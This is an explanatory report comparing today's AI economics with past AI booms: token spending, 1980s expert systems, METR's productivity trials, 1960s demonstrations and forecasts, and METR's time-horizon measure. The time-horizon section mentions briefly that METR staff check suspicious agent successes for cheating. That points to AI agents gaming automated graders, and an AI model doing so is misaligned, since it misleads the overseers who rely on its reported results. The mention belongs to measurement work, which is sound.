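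Automated agents complicate the count because one request can set off hours of work and use millions of tokens. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) looked for agents that work around the clock. If token use were spread evenly over the week, Sunday would have about 14% of it. Sunday's share was 9.8% at the end of 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of card purchases. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The data are evidence against software factories that run without people, but they don't rule out agents that answer customers' emails, which would also have less to do on Sundays. The weekly pattern also can't show how much weekday use came from people typing and how much from agents they had started.

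Token counts could mislead investors in AI much as traffic figures misled investors in telecoms. In October 2026, the average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell 21%, while their spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. These figures imply that token use grew by about 28% in a month. If these rates lasted a year, token use would multiply by about 19, while spending would rise by less than 30%. One month is too short to establish a trend. Customers benefit from cheaper tokens, but only their spending helps pay for data centres.

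## Whether customers gain from what they buy

A company can pay for AI, use it every day and still be no better off, because the cost of checking, correcting and maintaining it often becomes clear only later. In the 1980s, AI companies had working products and large corporate customers, and at least one AI program saved its owner millions of dollars a year. Many of these companies still failed before the decade ended.

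### Expert systems and their upkeep

The main product of that boom was the expert system. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibition panel from 1985–86, described it as a program containing hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which its builders wrote after talking to human experts. A rule for car repairs might be that if the engine won't turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is probably flat. The program looked for rules that matched the facts of a case, added their conclusions to those facts and then looked again.

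The best-known expert system was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check customers' orders. A typical DEC computer had about 90 components, and some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Before XCON, technical editors corrected each order and wrote instructions for assembling the computer, which held up production. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, originally named R1, to do this work. It added missing parts and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year.

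XCON also grew much harder to maintain. It had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, 2,500 by 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. DEC kept changing its products, so about half the rules changed every year, which in 1987 meant about 12 every working day. DEC's engineers needed a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the system themselves. Polit, a DEC employee, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that DEC later trained maintenance staff with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. By 1987 XCON still worked well, but DEC was rewriting it in a new programming language to make it easier to change.

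DEC could easily afford this maintenance. If each rule change took one person a full day, XCON needed 12 or 13 full-time staff, and even at $100,000 each they would have cost only about $1.3 million a year. The chemical company Du Pont instead built hundreds of small systems. An executive there claimed that a typical one took a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. A full-time maintainer could have cost as much as the system saved, so small systems were worthwhile only if they needed very little maintenance.

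### The collapse of the 1980s AI industry

Many AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that used more memory than the shared computers of the 1970s could easily provide. Symbolics, founded in 1980 mainly by people from MIT's AI laboratory, sold computers designed to run it. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that the company's product sales fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. Its revenue from training and consulting doubled in that time, but only to $25.5 million. A Symbolics machine could cost more than $50,000, while ordinary workstations were much cheaper, could run other software and were getting better at running Lisp. Customers could therefore stop buying Lisp machines without giving up on AI.

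Governments had helped to finance the boom. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The US military research agency DARPA followed in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a self-driving vehicle. Many of the expert-system projects that DARPA funded used Symbolics machines, so part of the company's revenue depended on military budgets.

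*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a discussion about a possible collapse, held at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), when sales were still growing. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, both government programmes failed, every start-up closed and nobody could get money for AI. Some people already called this an "AI winter". He thought it unlikely. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Big companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in the subject, and he expected executives to complain to the Defense Department when those groups disappointed them. John McDermott, XCON's creator, thought disappointed customers would just become better informed.

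An audience member then asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON. John McDermott named several, but he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money the systems saved. He could say only that people who worked with them found them valuable. His answer was a better warning than any of the panel's forecasts, because it showed how little evidence there was that customers were benefiting.

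Much of the worst case came true. According to *AI winter*, a history of the funding cuts, the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987 and the Strategic Computing Initiative stopped new spending on AI in 1988. Japan's project quietly abandoned its original goals in the 1990s.

### What happened to the systems

Many companies kept using expert systems after the firms that sold the tools failed. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter for people who managed and built these systems, reported that customers were becoming more confident and buying tools that ran on their existing mainframes. It estimated that US sales of mainframe tools rose from $11 million in 1988 to $22 million in 1989. Several hundred large or medium-sized systems were in use, along with several thousand small ones. But the newsletter's readers were optimistic, and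 its forecasts were too high. It had forecast sales of 7,000 mid-priced tools in 1989, but customers bought about 4,500.

For *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) telephoned the companies that had built commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. About a third of the systems were still thriving in 1992, and most of the others had fallen into disuse. If the rate was steady, companies gave up about a fifth of the remaining systems each year. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published accounts of 440 systems in use and described them as indispensable to effective management. Gill's method is better for finding out whether the benefits lasted, because the survey relied on publications, and people are much more likely to write a paper about a new system than about one they have just switched off.

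Gill found that most of the abandoned systems were dropped because users would not accept them, their developers left, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because they had failed technically or economically. Some companies also struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it. Gill classes these as management problems, but several were also costs of ownership. If a system stops being useful when its developer leaves, the cost of keeping that developer is part of the cost of the system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) gave a more technical explanation in *AI: great expectations*, writing that expert systems were "extremely brittle" when circumstances differed from those their rules covered, and that broadening the rules had proved frustratingly difficult. The two explanations are compatible, because brittle systems need more upkeep.

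A buyer of AI can estimate its benefit in the same way now:

net benefit = value of extra or better work − price − cost of checking and correcting − cost of maintenance and training

Outsiders rarely know all of these amounts, but customers have some idea of them when they decide whether to renew. A renewal after two or three years is therefore better evidence that the customer gains than a first purchase is. It is weaker evidence if the customer is locked into a long contract, or if managers are afraid to be seen without AI.

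### METR's trials with programmers

Programming is the best place to test whether AI produces a net benefit, since programmers are among its heaviest users. In early experiments, AI reduced the time needed for artificial coding tasks by 21% in one case and 56% in another. Other researchers counted lines of code or completed changes in real projects, but AI can increase those without making programmers more productive, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

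METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, tried to avoid both problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The group recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each one. They paid the developers $150 an hour and compared how long tasks took with and without AI, including time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the work.

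Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large time savings.

The setting was unusually hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew the projects well. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the trial, before. Becker and colleagues warn that their result does not show that AI is useless in other work. The trial's most lasting lesson is probably that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

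METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not show that AI saved time. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than the trial measured. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

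This kind of selection can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours, and AI would halve the time for three of them but make no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time. If the developer keeps two of those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to about 6%.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated an overall speedup of 6%. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers raised the estimate to 20%, but the analyst deliberately chose assumptions that would give a high figure. METR also had trouble measuring time when developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the original trial method unreliable for these reasons, so METR can no longer give a firm figure for how much time AI saves experienced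 programmers.

### Speed and value

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about the value of their work as well as its speed. The two can differ a lot. A researcher who uses AI to make an elaborate chart in an hour instead of two days has saved time only if the chart was worth two days of work. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

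Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the gain from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had previously taken half of a researcher's time and that AI did not help with the other half. In a standard economic model, the gain in total output is then

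8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

The exponent is the share of time spent on coding. The result barely changes if researchers can substitute coding for other work more or less easily than the model assumes, but it depends on how much the extra code is worth. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, Kwa's more detailed model gives a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Some of the code may also be for things nobody would have bothered to make by hand. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree.

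That is strong evidence of a benefit at a leading AI company, but not a good reason to expect the same elsewhere. Anthropic's staff know the tools unusually well. More code also creates more work for the people who review and maintain it. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites research by DORA, Google's software-delivery research programme, which linked AI to both faster delivery and less stable software. Repairing unstable software takes time, as updating XCON's rules did.

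### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

The most widely quoted evidence that businesses don't benefit from AI is *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA. It stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and news reports often turned this into a claim that 95% of AI pilots had failed. The report was based on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences.

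The 95% figure comes from the report's results for specialised AI tools. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded. The report found that about 40% of all organisations had successfully put general tools such as ChatGPT into use.

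The definition of success was also demanding and somewhat subjective, since users or executives had to have noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee an hour a week might fail that test, especially in the first six months. The sample was small and did not represent businesses generally. Project NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, which its report recommended. The report is reasonable evidence that many companies struggled to get specialised tools working in early 2025, but the 95% figure is not a reliable estimate of AI's failure rate.

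A later survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, with a much larger sample, produced less dramatic but still discouraging results. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These figures are executives' judgements rather than measurements, and METR's first trial showed how unreliable such judgements can be. But if executives tend to overstate AI's benefits, the lack of reported gains is more striking.

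Light use explains part of this. These executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with AI. Someone who works 40 hours a week and gets twice as much done during those 1.5 hours produces less than 4% more in total, and a firm could easily miss a gain that small among the normal changes in its sales and costs.

The gains are clearer where employees do similar tasks many times a day and managers already measure the results. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that those with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced workers gained the most, and the most experienced gained little. This fits METR's finding that AI did not help developers who already knew their projects well.

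### Gains that arrive late

National statistics give optimists some support. Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that US productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. His estimate relied on a revision that greatly lowered the count of new jobs while output held up. But productivity can jump for many reasons, including companies becoming cautious about hiring, and one good year cannot show how much of the increase came from AI.

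Brynjolfsson and others argue that larger gains from AI will come after companies reorganise their work. The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, which saved little. The big improvement didn't come until the 1920s, when they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory around the flow of work.

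Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year, and their company assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. If output falls to $9.5 million, measured productivity drops by 5%, because the statistics count the five employees' hours but not the value of the new methods they are developing. If the redesign later raises output to $11 million, productivity will be 10% higher than before the change. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

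The argument that the main benefits will come later is plausible, but its supporters can use it to explain away any disappointing result. People who sold expert systems expected the same. In early 1990, Cutter Information Corp. told its readers that company-wide use was just beginning and that 1991 and 1992 would be even better. Gill's survey shows that many companies were abandoning their systems during those years.

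Some companies have already cut back on AI. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of businesses said they had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. But companies should expect to drop many cheap experiments, and a failed trial is less serious than giving up a system that employees have relied on for years. A smaller AI bill can also be good for the customer. When the price per token falls, as it did for Ramp's customers in October 2026, a company can run the same work for less, although its supplier loses revenue.

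If the J-curve applies to AI, companies that adopted it early and reorganised around it should show gains before companies that only bought subscriptions, and they should keep paying for it after the novelty has worn off. Outside researchers could test this by following the companies that adopted AI in 2023, including those that later gave it up, as Gill did with the expert systems of 1987.

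## Why the successes of 1960s AI did not scale

AI in the 1950s and 1960s had hardly any customers who could say whether they benefited from it, so people judged it by demonstrations. Most of these were honest, but the programs worked in toy domains, small and simplified settings that left out what made the real problem hard. The boldest forecasts based on them were badly wrong.

### The demonstrations

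On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences on punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports that the program had six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who ran the project with IBM, and the linguist Paul Garvin chose the roughly sixty sentences themselves. Many were close variants, such as "TNT is produced from coal" and "Ammonite is obtained from saltpeter."

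The rules used number codes in the program's dictionary. Russian puts the two words for "major general" in the opposite order to English. The first Russian word had the code 21 and the second had 110. When the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse. It could also handle some ambiguous words. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", but the two words take different endings, so the program could choose by spelling alone.

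Dostert predicted that computers might translate important kinds of text in "five, perhaps three, years". He estimated that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words, and Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his view that roughly 100 rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general. He therefore expected a vocabulary 80 times larger to need only about 17 times as many rules.

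Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work in 1957 on the General Problem Solver, a program that could reason. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal and picked an action that would reduce the difference. If that action was not yet possible, making it possible became a new goal. The program could prove simple theorems in logic and solve puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, but only after someone had described the problem in its terms and listed which actions reduced which differences.

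In the mid-1960s, Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT program solved algebra problems written in English. In one problem, Tom runs 45 advertisements, and the number of customers he gets is twice the square of 20% of that number. STUDENT answered 162. It turned phrases like "twice" and "the square of" into symbols, and needed no information about what a customer or an advertisement is. Thomas Evans's ANALOGY program answered intelligence-test questions of the form "shape A is to shape B as shape C is to which of these five shapes?"

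The most impressive program of the period was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. Users typed English commands to stack blocks on a simulated table, then asked questions about what had happened. SHRDLU queried ambiguous or impossible commands. It had a complete record of the table, so it could often settle the meaning of a sentence by checking which reading fitted the blocks. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) pointed out that even a conversation about this tiny world was slow and used nearly all of a large computer's capacity.

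### The forecasts

Simon predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "be substantially solved".

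Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced the best-known forecasts to their sources and thinks later writers often exaggerate them. Simon's 1960 sentence comes from a discussion of which jobs people would keep. He expected them to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. This context softens his economic forecast more than his technical one, since people can keep a job that a machine can also do.

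In 1970, *Life* magazine published an even bolder forecast, quoting Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated what a Stanford robot could do, so it is poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

Between 1962 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his forecast for advanced AI by 16 years. He first guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in 1994, give or take ten years.

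### The combinatorial explosion

A program that solves a puzzle by search tries each possible action, then each action that could follow it, until it reaches the goal. With *b* choices at each of *d* steps, it may have to examine *b*ᵈ cases. Suppose there are ten choices at each step and the computer can examine 100,000 cases a second, which is generous for the 1960s.

| Steps to the solution | Cases | Time needed |
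|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 100 million | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10 billion | 28 hours |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 4 months |
| 14 | 100 trillion | 32 years |
| 16 | 10 quadrillion | 3,200 years |

A computer a million times faster would get the program only from six steps to twelve in the same ten seconds. Solving the six-step puzzle was therefore little reason to expect that a better computer could manage sixteen steps. The rapid growth in computation as steps are added is called the combinatorial explosion, and Lighthill singled it out as a general cause of AI's disappointments.

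A heuristic, or rule of thumb about which choices to try, can greatly shorten a search. If it correctly narrows ten choices to three at every step, the sixteen-step puzzle has 3¹⁶, or 43 million, cases, and takes seven minutes instead of 3,200 years. But such rules are hard to find. Lighthill thought programs succeeded only when people had built into them a great deal of their own knowledge of the particular problem.

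Some heuristics are more general than that. One is alpha–beta pruning, which Donald Michie, founder of the AI research group at Edinburgh, mentioned in his reply to Lighthill. A game-playing program that uses it stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it already has. At best, this reduces *b*ᵈ cases to about *b*ᵈᐟ², so the program can look twice as far ahead in the same time. It works for chess, draughts and many other games, but the number of cases still grows exponentially.

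### The knowledge that toy domains leave out

Faster search would not have solved the problem Yehoshua Bar-Hillel found in machine translation. MIT appointed him in 1951 to the first post devoted to studying machine translation, and by the end of the decade he was its best-known critic. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives the example of a story in which a little boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

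Readers know at once that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Unlike the two meanings of *ugl-*, the two meanings of "pen" have the same spelling. Nearby words are not a reliable guide either. A program that took "inkstand" as a sign of a writing pen would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the computer the missing fact. He replied that it would then need "a universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, since people also infer facts they have never memorised. Anyone who knows a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would. Winograd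 avoided most of this difficulty because a table of blocks involves so few facts.

Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success was misleading. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, because many of its words have several meanings. A program that settled the meaning of all but four words, each with three possible meanings, would leave 81 versions (3⁴). It would have eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, but the last four words could take many times more work than all the others.

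### Early warnings about translation

Bar-Hillel (1953) had written before the Georgetown demonstration that accurate, fully automatic translation seemed "out of the question in the near future". He repeated the warning to the US Office of Naval Research in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959). Oettinger (1963), who had worked on machine translation, agreed with the main points of Bar-Hillel's critique and attributed the popularity of full automation as a goal to overzealous promoters and the "wishful thinking of potential users".

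*Language and Machines* (1966), a report to the US government by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), came to a similar conclusion. It included four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics", and another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". In a separate test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts read 21% more slowly than those with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

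Human editors could correct the errors, but the corrected translations cost the US Air Force $36 per 1,000 words, compared with $33 for a human contractor. There was also no shortage of translators. The government's main translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Even Garvin, who had worked out the rules for the 1954 demonstration, told the committee he would not advise his company to set up a machine translation service.

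ALPAC pointed out that the translations from the 1954 demonstration were easier to read than the output of ten years later, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that it was unfair to compare general systems working on unfamiliar text with a small system built for the specific sentences it translated. That is a good defence of the later researchers, whose work had not gone backwards, but it also confirms that the 1954 demonstration could not show how well a computer would translate ordinary text.

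Hutchins accepts that ALPAC was right about the poor quality of machine translation, but criticises it for considering only the US government's need for translations from Russian and ignoring the needs of business. The committee supported research into how computers could process language, and its chairman suggested spending $2.5–3 million a year on it, but the public mostly heard that machine translation was hopeless. Nelson (1967) found that only a few US institutions still had translation projects.

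### Dreyfus and the limits of perceptrons

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people do not think by searching through explicit rules, and that programs built this way would not become generally intelligent. AI researchers mostly ignored him. Muehlhauser expected to side with them, but after reading the report he concluded that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to a computer programmed with the methods of the time.

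Minsky was also a critic, although of a rival approach. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Seymour Papert proved limits on simple neural networks. A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. This requires:

- *w*₁ > θ and *w*₂ > θ, so that either input alone gives "yes"
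- 0 ≤ θ, so that two zeros give "no"
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ, so that two ones give "no"

The first two conditions make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than θ, which contradicts the third. No choice of weights can work.

The book also examined larger perceptrons, which combine many small detectors that each cover part of a picture. To tell whether a picture contains an odd number of dark squares, a perceptron needs at least one detector that covers every square. A perceptron that can do this for a small picture therefore needs larger detectors, not just more of them, to do it for a larger picture.

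These proofs are still correct, but Minsky and Papert were wrong to suspect that networks with more layers would be a dead end. Adding one layer is enough to solve the two-input problem, and researchers later found practical ways to train networks with many layers. According to a standard AI textbook cited by Muehlhauser, funding for neural network research fell to almost nothing soon after Minsky and Papert's book appeared. Funders who treated a limit on one design as a limit on all neural networks abandoned the research that led to today's AI.

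### Lighthill and his critics

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's review because it wanted an outsider's opinion, and he spent two months on it. He approved in principle of AI for practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He objected to the work between these two areas, including robots and general problem-solving programs, which he thought had failed to unify the field. The council published his report with replies from four other scientists. The council's confidence in AI did not recover for almost a decade.

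In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Stanford AI pioneer John McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. He also accused Lighthill of overlooking AI's main scientific purpose, which was to study how problem solving works, whether a person or a machine does it. McCarthy weakened his first reply by admitting that some researchers had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics, and that the inventors of general schemes such as the General Problem Solver had overestimated them and made predictions that failed as a result.

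McCarthy also thought that much AI research had the "look ma, no hands" disease. A researcher would make a computer do something new and publish a paper saying so. Often the paper didn't explain how the program worked, so readers could not tell whether it would work on anything else.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued in the *Lighthill Report* that failed forecasts were irrelevant to the value of what researchers had achieved. That is fair as a judgement of the science, but funders who had paid for the forecast results had reason to care. He also argued, with good reason, that robots were worth building because researchers discovered how messy real images were only when they tried to make machines interpret them. Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their views. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill.

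Lighthill was mostly right about the next 25 years. Some scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill thought that all-purpose intelligence was as remote as ever, and expected progress to come from specialised programs. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that a program would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978. But Lighthill was too pessimistic about some narrower tasks. He wrote that recognising handwriting seemed "completely out of reach", but by the 1990s banks and post offices were using computers to read it.

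The critics were generally right about the programs they examined but wrong to generalise to all computers. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out which kind of pen he meant. Language models now do so easily, using what they have learned from huge amounts of text. He was right that programs lacked the necessary knowledge, but he did not foresee that a machine could acquire it this way, without anyone writing the universal encyclopedia by hand.

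### How many people believed it

Many researchers expected slower progress than Simon and Minsky did. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The survey came after several public disappointments, so it may understate the optimism of 1960, but Muehlhauser knows of no earlier one. He also found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no forecast, and later readers remember the bold predictions partly because cautious researchers seldom made any.

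Some well-informed people were openly sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who later chaired ALPAC. Pierce said he was no expert on computers. When Minsky offered to bet on what machines would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

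Muehlhauser guesses that he could have been swept up in the optimism if he had spent under 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to Simon, Minsky and others like them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He recognises hindsight may have influenced this guess, but anyone who looked could have found the sceptics' arguments.

Investors could not have lost much on a 1960s AI bubble, because there were hardly any AI shares to buy. Governments paid for most of the research, and companies earned very little from selling AI. ALPAC put US government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer for translation research in the United States, since the larger figure includes foreign projects and computer equipment. Lighthill believed computer makers supported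 chess programs because an impressive victory would help them sell computers.

Funders would therefore have learned almost nothing about this boom from share prices and revenue. They had to judge the technology itself, and ALPAC showed that they could do so by comparing machine translation with human translators on cost, speed and quality.

### Four tests for a demonstration

A funder in the 1960s could have applied four tests to a new program without waiting to see whether its forecasts came true. If the program failed them, its success in a demonstration would have been a poor basis for predicting success elsewhere. The underlying idea could still have been good, as perceptrons show.

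The first is to measure performance as the problem grows. A faster computer helps a lot if doubling the length of a puzzle doubles the time a program needs, but it hardly helps if every extra step multiplies the time by ten. Researchers need to report results for several problem sizes, because one impressive result can't show how quickly the difficulty grows. Dostert could have tested his estimate of 100 rules for 20,000 words with little work, by counting the rules his program needed for 250, 500 and 1,000 words.

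Outsiders should also choose the problems, preferably after the developers have finished the program. Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences and the dictionary, whereas ALPAC's space-biology article contained whatever its authors had needed to write. Chess is artificial, but it passes this test because the opponent chooses half the moves. That helps explain why Lighthill could rate chess programs so accurately, as equal to an experienced club player.

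A third test is how much knowledge people must build in by hand for each new task. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, was one of the few that Lighthill praised. It succeeded because its developers had studied the relevant chemistry in great detail, but that knowledge did not carry over to other tasks, such as translating Russian. If the tenth task takes as much expert labour as the first, the developers have not built a general program, though they can still build useful programs for individual tasks, as the makers of expert systems later did.

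Finally, someone should try the program outside the demonstration and record how it fails as well as how often. Bar-Hillel gave the example of a translation program with a chemistry dictionary that gives each Russian word its usual chemical meaning. The dictionary would nearly always be right, but when a word had another meaning, the program could produce a sensible English sentence that was wrong. An editor who did not check the Russian would have no reason to correct it.

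## Whether today's measured capability carries over to real work

Today's AI does well on three of the four tests for a demonstration. Current models can complete much longer tasks than those of a year ago, they have solved famous problems that outsiders posed, and one model can do many kinds of work without specialists writing rules for each. They do much worse on the fourth test, in which people give them ordinary work and judge the results themselves.

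### Longer tasks

METR tracks how AI copes with longer tasks by measuring its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current method:

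1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and work through many steps, attempts each task six times. Software grades the results, and METR's staff check suspicious successes for cheating.
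3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures, using the logarithm of task length. For a task of length *t*, the curve is

   chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

4. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h* the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1). The value of *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's data for recent models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

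| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that *k* is about 0.77, which means it has a 25% chance of completing a 20-hour task. If the same curve held for very short tasks, Opus 4.5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. The 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon barely moved, so dependable work improved much less than the headline figure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the 80% figures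 may be about 20% too low, though that estimate is very uncertain.

A horizon of five hours describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long people take to do it. People often misread it as the time an AI can work alone, but agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people METR times are new to each problem, so their five hours should be compared with five hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

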